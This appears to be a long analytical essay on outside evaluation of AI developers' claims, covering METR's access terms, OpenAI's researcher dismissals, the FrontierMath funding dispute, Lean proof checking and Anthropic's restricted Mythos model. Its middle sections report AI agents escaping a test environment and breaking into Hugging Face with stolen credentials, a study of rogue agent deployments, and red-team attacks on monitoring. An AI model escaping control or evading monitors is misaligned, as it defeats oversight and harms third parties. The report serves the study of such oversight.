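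A developer could measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting known flaws in a draft risk report. In 2025 METR suggested a similar test for Anthropic's monitors, using models deliberately trained to misbehave. Two reviewers working separately on the same material would also give an estimate. If one found 10 errors and the other found 8, with 4 in common, the second would have caught 40% of the first one's errors. If those 8 were also about 40% of all the errors, there would be about 20 in total, including about 6 that neither reviewer found.

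The calculation works only if the reviewers do not influence each other. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the 2025 report and, like METR, endorsed its conclusion. But METR received a draft of that team's review soon after starting its own. One reviewer may therefore have learned of some of the shared errors from the other, which would make the estimate of undiscovered errors too low.

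## The terms on which developers admit outside evaluators

Evaluators who work with a developer's private evidence do so under an agreement with that developer, which sets how much they see and who can block or cut their report. In autumn 2026 there was no common standard for these agreements, so evaluators negotiated the terms with the companies they were about to examine.

METR's terms have improved since its first pilots, which it conducted under non-disclosure agreements. Later, some companies required it to submit certain reports for their approval. In 2026 it gained the right to publish without approval, first in a study of four companies and then inside Anthropic, though it made concessions in return.

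### The four-company pilot

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR spent a month from 16 February 2026 studying whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and supplied private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which private facts it could disclose. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

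The companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the use of its private information, so one that saw the process going badly could leave and never appear in the report. All four named companies completed the pilot, but readers cannot tell from the list of participants whether another company started and withdrew.

An invented example shows what information readers lose this way. Suppose 1,000 developers each claim that their agents are under control, and 800 of the claims are true. Half of the developers with true claims and half of those with false claims invite an evaluator who, like the lenient voucher described earlier, endorses 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. The evaluator endorses 420 claims and rejects 80, and only 20 of the rejected claims are true. If the evaluator publishes the rejections,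 readers will give each rejected claim a 25% chance of being true. If those 80 developers leave silently, readers can't distinguish them from the 500 that never took part, and will give all 580 claims a 72% chance.

Participants could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR noted a removal publicly only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says it did not note the removal of several interesting supporting details. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement that nothing else important was missing.

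METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and it openly says that this influenced both the silent exit and smaller decisions, such as setting a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

A careful writer might leave out a weak and marginal claim anyway. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, because a customer or a government may want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents worst, and METR was in a rare position to say. All these choices favoured the companies. A commenter on METR's summary described the imbalance: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

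### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, the three planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

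The investigators still had too much to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also said they had considered, while drafting and editing, the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. An evaluator with this worry may soften a report even if it doesn't care about its own relationship with the company.

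On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access", and his company endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

In private talks, however, both companies were as late as 5 October seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind already in use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information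 without the company's consent.

One of the sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that the account of it seeking significant control did not apply to all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports, but that it removed confidential information as standard practice and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

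The fear of leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public to siloed even within METR. Having a colleague observe would reduce the risk of leaks, but employees might speak less openly.

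Evaluators had published minimum conditions in a September letter signed by more than 200 researchers. It called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR added specific terms for developers to accept, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced terms that met much of this list for METR, but not for its other evaluators.

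### Anthropic's three tiers

The table combines the account by Reuters with the fuller one by Clubic, a French technology news site.

| Tier | Who is in it | What they may see | Who approves publication | What Anthropic may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow investigation | Anthropic | Anything, since it can refuse publication |
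| Second | Neither account names anyone | More information than the first tier | The evaluator | Material in narrow categories; the evaluator may object publicly |
| Third | Six METR employees | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see | The evaluator | The same as in the second tier |

The six METR employees have company laptops and desks at Anthropic, which encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models (their "architecture") remain off limits. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the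 team's work.

METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. If Anthropic removes too much, METR may say so without revealing what was removed. These terms are better than those for METR's November report on accelerating research, a separate project in which Anthropic could remove any non-public information.

It is less clear whether the new terms would have kept the evidence that Anthropic cut in that report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged information and details of model architecture as the material that can be removed. If the list is complete, METR could have published data on training efficiency and computing power. But Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as commercial secrets, so it may interpret the categories more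 broadly. The first large redaction that METR disputes under these terms will show how narrow the categories are.

The first tier offers readers much less. SecureBio, which published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Readers will know that Anthropic consented to the publication of any favourable review, but if no review appears, they won't know whether SecureBio found a serious problem, the two disagreed over secrets, or the work ran late. Anthropic says new evaluators start with fewer rights while they show that they can keep secrets and do the work, and that it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

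Having an evaluator earn the right to publish without permission may be a reasonable way to build trust, but the evaluator earns that right partly by satisfying the company it is evaluating. A harsh first review would test whether the company grants the right based only on competence and discretion.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on simulated attacks and on tests of its models' behaviour and safeguards. Clubic reports that each side plans to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic has begun talks with Hugging Face and others.

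### OpenAI's dismissals

In early October, during the negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says that talking to METR "was my job" and that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He says it didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing.

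Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter in which the researchers say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

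In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had also found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what the breach was. It denied ever firing anyone for raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

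OpenAI's reply does not mention METR, but the two sides may agree more than it seems about METR's part in the firings. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Contact with outside evaluators therefore probably played some part. The two sides dispute whether that contact broke a rule, what else OpenAI found, and whether the stated reason was the real one. Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never saw it.

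The dismissals could weaken evaluations whoever is right. Employees who don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may say less to the next evaluator, and a clause about publication doesn't help with information the evaluator never receives. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI did not cut METR off. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI chose METR as one of its assessors.

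### What OpenAI and other developers now offer

OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the four organisations involved.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, has the most detailed published terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months, testing four claims:

- that training did not reward models for subverting their developers;
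- that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- that models have not attempted it during internal use;
- that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough to be tested against evidence, unlike a general claim of low risk. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

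Apollo's terms are stricter about what employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. This rule guards against publishing claims from employees who are wrong or know only part of the story, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to contradict its official account. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to report the refusal, so readers will learn more than they would if Apollo left without explanation.

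METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and, under a preliminary agreement, test OpenAI's monitoring again. METR may set its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce, an AI research lab, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks like contract work.

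Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

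OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme because OpenAI adopted it voluntarily, but he also thinks it breaks Altman's promise. He is probably right on both counts. Anthropic's six evaluators may start with roughly an employee's access and accept specific exclusions. OpenAI's assessors start with a list of approved materials and people, so they are less likely to come across a problem that nobody anticipated when drawing up the list.

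Google and Meta, the other companies in METR's pilot, have joined the White House accord in which AI companies promise independent evaluation. The accord doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026.

### Whether METR is independent

According to Clubic, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. They point to Anthropic's ties to the AI safety movement, from which METR also emerged. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative American outlet, lists personal connections, mostly taken from the New York Post. Paul Christiano, who led the organisation from which METR split, once shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. METR's head, Beth Barnes, had close ties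 at university to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who founded two organisations associated with the movement.

These are weak grounds for suspecting METR of favouring Anthropic. METR separated from Christiano's organisation in 2023, the marriage connects Anthropic to the movement rather than to METR, and the article gives no example of METR softening a finding for a friend. A shared outlook is a more serious concern. People who already fear advanced AI should be harder to persuade that a model is safe and easier to persuade that AI research is accelerating dangerously. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against METR's acceleration report than against its risk reviews.

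*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay from within the AI safety community, makes the opposite complaint, accusing evaluation organisations of consistently avoiding any mention of extinction. According to the essay, this appeals to employees and funders who care about that risk but don't want to say so publicly.

METR's main reply concerns money. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, and it doesn't need fees from developers because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does use developers' free model access for research as well as evaluations. By contrast, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of Accenture's work, although it says that evaluators should not depend on it financially and thinks that governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

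Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for this work unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. An evaluator's income would then not depend on any one company's approval, though developers as a group would still be paying.

But although METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost." METR's own account of the four-company pilot supports her claim, at least on tone and the choice of what to include, but it doesn't show that METR has changed a verdict to keep its access.

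Developers also choose their evaluators, and might choose lenient ones. Anthropic's choice of METR is some evidence against this, because METR had already criticised the company's risk arguments in public. Still, METR had agreed with the main conclusion each time, so it had never publicly said that Anthropic's models were too dangerous.

### Bank examiners and the number of evaluators

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking early. By this comparison, occasional reviews of finished reports are not enough, because an examiner on site can also see how staff reach a decision, including objections that never make it into the final document.

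Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a regulator sends the examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and could decline to renew the arrangement. The third level of Brundage and colleagues' proposed assurance scale requires authority to examine any system or decision, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has granted.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, objects that the team is too small. He says large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of practice, and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Employee-level access gives the six as many documents as an employee has, and they must read them while designing their own tests. Krell would prefer six evaluators to none, but would treat their findings as pilot results and watch whether the team grows as the models become more capable.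 Others quoted in the article were more enthusiastic, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for."

The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell, because three researchers could not read the records of a single incident without relying on AI agents they did not fully trust. More time will help the METR team at Anthropic, but the team also has a whole company to cover.

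A small team is more likely to miss a rare problem than a widespread one. Suppose, for illustration, that the six can read a random 5% of Anthropic's internal incident reports. If a problem appears in 60 reports, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it appears in 20, the chance is 64%, and if it appears in only one, it is 5%. Six people could therefore do well at finding a bad habit that is common across the company but could easily miss a single serious event. Tips from employees would improve those odds by directing the evaluators to the right report, if employees feel safe giving them.

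## FrontierMath, a benchmark funded by a developer it tested

METR read Anthropic's private evidence before giving its opinion. A developer can also benefit from an outsider's reputation without asking for an opinion, by running the outsider's test itself and announcing the score. OpenAI did this in December 2024 with FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models) from the research institute Epoch AI.

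Epoch had launched FrontierMath a month earlier, with hundreds of new problems. According to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, the mathematicians who helped included Fields Medallists, and one medallist, Terence Tao, called the problems "extremely challenging" in a review for Epoch. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a computer can check. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2%.

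A score on these problems was credible because hardly anyone had seen them. If a model's training text includes a problem's solution, a right answer may show only that the model remembers it. Epoch kept nearly all of FrontierMath private. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. Epoch also set the difficulty, so a company seemed unable to choose questions that suited its model.

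On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its unreleased model o3 and said it had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the company had obtained this result internally with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a great deal of computing power on each question. OpenAI also announced a score of 10% or less but did not clearly explain how the two runs differed, and news coverage reported the higher figure.

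Epoch had neither run the test nor endorsed the result. Its reputation gave readers reason to believe that the problems were hard and secret, but it could not protect them against a false score, as a voucher that rarely approves false claims would.

### What came out in January 2025

A contractor who had worked on the benchmark then complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI and that an acknowledgement appeared only on the day of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying.

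Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a "holdout" set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

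Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. Epoch asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI therefore controlled when the public learned of its role, and for the first weeks after launch, readers believed the benchmark had no such tie.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding or OpenAI's access to the data. But Epoch later wrote that it could still have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them, without naming the company, but not systematically. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness.

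Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access. Besiroglu said OpenAI had given a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems, and that the company's employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out". Epoch's longer statement covered ownership and access but not training. Several commenters, including a contributor to the benchmark, doubted that a promise would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it.

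OpenAI could also have gained from the problems without training on them, by using them to choose between versions of a model. If 20 versions each have a true success rate of 10% on a set of 180 such problems, their scores will still differ by luck. If that luck is independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 14%. Choosing a version this way could inflate a model's score by a few points, but not from 10% to 25%.

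The holdout set was Epoch's remedy. A model that had seen the solutions to the other problems should do noticeably worse on the holdout. Fifty problems are enough to expose a large difference, since a model that can truly solve 25% of them would get five or fewer right less than 1% of the time, but a score of 20% would prove little either way.

In January, however, this check did not yet exist. Besiroglu wrote in his reply that the holdout set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score and thought the company had no incentive to lie about its internal tests, but he added that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete."

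### Epoch's test of the released model

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. As Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch published its own results on 18 April. The model scored about 10%, well below the 25% that OpenAI had announced but close to the lower of the two December figures.

OpenAI and Epoch offered three explanations for the gap. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI said the released o3 was "tuned for speed", so the public had a different version of the model. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software, or that it might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

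The change of problems cannot account for most of the difference, so much of it must come from the model or the computing power. The released o3 solved 10% of the 290 problems, or 29. Even if the larger set contained the smaller one and all 29 correct answers fell within it, the released o3 would have solved only 16% of the older problems.

The drop is also weak evidence of cheating. OpenAI held the solutions to most of the 290 problems, so a model that had memorised them should have done well on Epoch's test too, unless the released version had lost what the December version had learned. The 25% was probably a real result from a configuration that customers could not use. Epoch tested the released version, so its result neither confirmed nor refuted the announced score.

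Publicly available models took some time to catch up. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), no model had reached 25% in Epoch's results by September 2025, though GPT-5 came very close. As a description of what o3 would do for its users, the December figure was too high by a factor of about two and a half.

| When | System | Who ran the test | Problems | Score |
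|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Leading models | Epoch | Original set | Under 2% |
| December 2024 | Unreleased o3 | OpenAI | Probably an early set of 180 | Over 25% at best |
| April 2025 | Released o3 | Epoch | 290 | About 10% |
| By September 2025 | GPT-5 | Epoch | 290 | 24.83% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Epoch | 48, hardest tier | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Epoch | Corrected sets | 87%, and 88% on the hardest tier |

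### The benchmark in 2026

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish this information. The benchmark's page now carries a notice that OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also lists the larger donations it receives by name and amount, including $70,000 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath.

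A developer can obtain a score without seeing the questions. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff entered the problems into Google's system and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them during the test. However, the system's 48% score is not directly comparable with other results, because Google did not limit how much computing the system could use, whereas Epoch normally does.

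An audit then found errors in the benchmark that were unrelated to OpenAI. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". Every model's score rose, but the ranking stayed much the same.

Everyone who quoted a FrontierMath score for a year and a half depended on the same faulty answers, a case of correlated exposure. Few outsiders could have spotted the faults because Epoch had published only twelve of the problems. The correction changed the scores more than the comparisons between models, since the errors had held all the models back in a similar way. The current leader is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so OpenAI's access cannot explain its lead.

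### Proofs that a computer can check

When a benchmark's answers are secret, its readers have to trust whoever keeps them. Anyone who can follow a mathematical proof can in principle check it, but in practice mathematics has what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, removes much of that bottleneck. The author writes out the argument in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the basic axioms of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem in the code is true, regardless of who wrote it or why.

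In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported OpenAI's warning that the others could contain problems. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the manuscripts without Lean code over a sign error.

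The blog sets out four questions to ask about such code:

- Does the statement in the code match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes it without errors?
- Does the proof use only Lean's standard axioms, or has the author slipped in an extra assumption?
- Does a second kernel agree?

Compiling a proof can be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more, runs to 13 million lines. The blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A sceptic might prefer to rent such a machine elsewhere, which anyone with the money can do.

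Most people will still take someone's word. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code and declared "full confidence" a day later. Readers who accept this are trusting the non-profit, but any well-equipped rival could quickly show if it were wrong.

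The kernel is software and can have bugs. AI agents are good at finding them, and Lean's developers had to explain two sets of kernel faults in August 2026. De Moura (2026) wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and that users can run a proof through all of them. As with human evaluators, the extra checks help only if they would not repeat the first one's mistake. One of the four is a translation of another into a different programming language, which protects against faults in a language's tools but less well against a flaw in the design they share.

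### What a checked proof leaves open

A kernel does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant. The Xena blog gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at a glance, but other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom Math has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a large catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the harder definitions.

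The blog also found that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but careless readers could easily assume it did, and authors make the same mistake about their own work. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website that checked its 26 Lean files using the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the website's pages claimed more than the files proved.

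A true theorem can also come with a faulty paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a correct statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot repaired the argument without saying so and returned code that compiled. The researchers then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with its Lean code. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives while the code needs five, and elsewhere the two reach different bounds by different arguments. The theorem holds, but the Lean code does not show that the paper's reasoning is sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* quotes no denial from OpenAI, which said its models may have found two distinct proofs.

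An announcement can overstate a checked theorem too. On 26 October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists mathematically, and that this was part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided whether they were convinced. Once the Lean code was released, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves a weak form of existence, which doesn't meet the official description of the problem unless other properties are proved with it. Woit is a hostile critic who calls the publicity fraudulent, but his objection is specific, and anyone who can read the code and the prize rules can now test it, which was impossible while the proof was private.

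Even a perfect match between code and paper leaves part of a capability claim unchecked. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported the company's statement that an average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The proofs show that the theorems are true, but readers still depend on OpenAI to learn how many attempts failed, how much the solutions cost and how much people helped.

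Epoch AI's newest benchmark, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. A model scores only by producing a proof or disproof in Lean. Nobody knew any solutions in August 2026, so a funder could not hold secret ones. Epoch published the code for the test and gave each model one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. It had AI write 18 of the 68 formal statements and is still seeking expert review of them. The format may also understate a model's ability, because translating even a short proof into Lean can take a huge amount of work, as when an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines.

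A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run. Epoch reported those extra solutions in a separate table, with the number of attempts and the cost of each success, and kept Astra's official score at 3%.

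## Claude Mythos Preview, a model most outsiders could not test

Epoch AI could test o3 for itself four months after OpenAI announced it, because by then the model was on sale. Anthropic, by contrast, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally, so anyone who wanted to check its claims had to rely mostly on the company itself, on organisations it had chosen to receive the model, and on a few evaluators.

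### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's main claim was about vulnerabilities, flaws in software that let attackers crash a machine or take it over. It wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting them. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Three of its examples had already been fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had sat for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a set of flaws in Linux that together gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

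Anthropic also claimed a large improvement in exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had done this with flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times in a test of 250 attempts. However, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every success used the same two flaws. With those two removed, the model still did better than its predecessors.

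Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding the details made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of the withheld documents and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the document. Once a document is released, readers can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic had it in April, but not that it is correct.

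Anthropic also hired security contractors to check reports before it sent them to maintainers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic calculated that if that rate held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. But it had sent the contractors the bugs it considered most severe, so the 198 may not resemble the rest.

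Anthropic said it restricted access because of the danger of misuse, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Its safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), an even smaller group had tried the model earlier, and Anthropic's Logan Graham said their "overwhelmingly clear" feedback led to the limited launch. Some of those who advised Anthropic to restrict the model would therefore probably keep their own access.

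### What the partners' statements were worth

Executives from eight of the partners gave statements for the announcement, parts of which a personal wiki reproduces in ai-era.pages.dev's *Project Glasswing*.

| Organisation | Gist of the statement | Evidence offered | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The model did substantially better on Microsoft's own security benchmark | Its own test | Sells access to the model |
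| Amazon Web Services | It is using the model in security work and on critical code | Own use, no results | Sells access to the model |
| Cisco | It can find and fix flaws at a new pace and scale | Own use, no results | Early access |
| Google | The model is available through its cloud service | None | Sells access to the model; builds similar tools |
| CrowdStrike | Attackers now exploit new flaws in minutes, not months | None | Sells security software |
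| Palo Alto Networks | Attacks will grow faster and more numerous, so companies should modernise their defences | None | Sells security software |
| Linux Foundation | The model could help volunteer maintainers who lack security teams | None | $2.5 million in donations from Anthropic passed through it |
| JPMorganChase | It will decide independently how to proceed | None | Early access |

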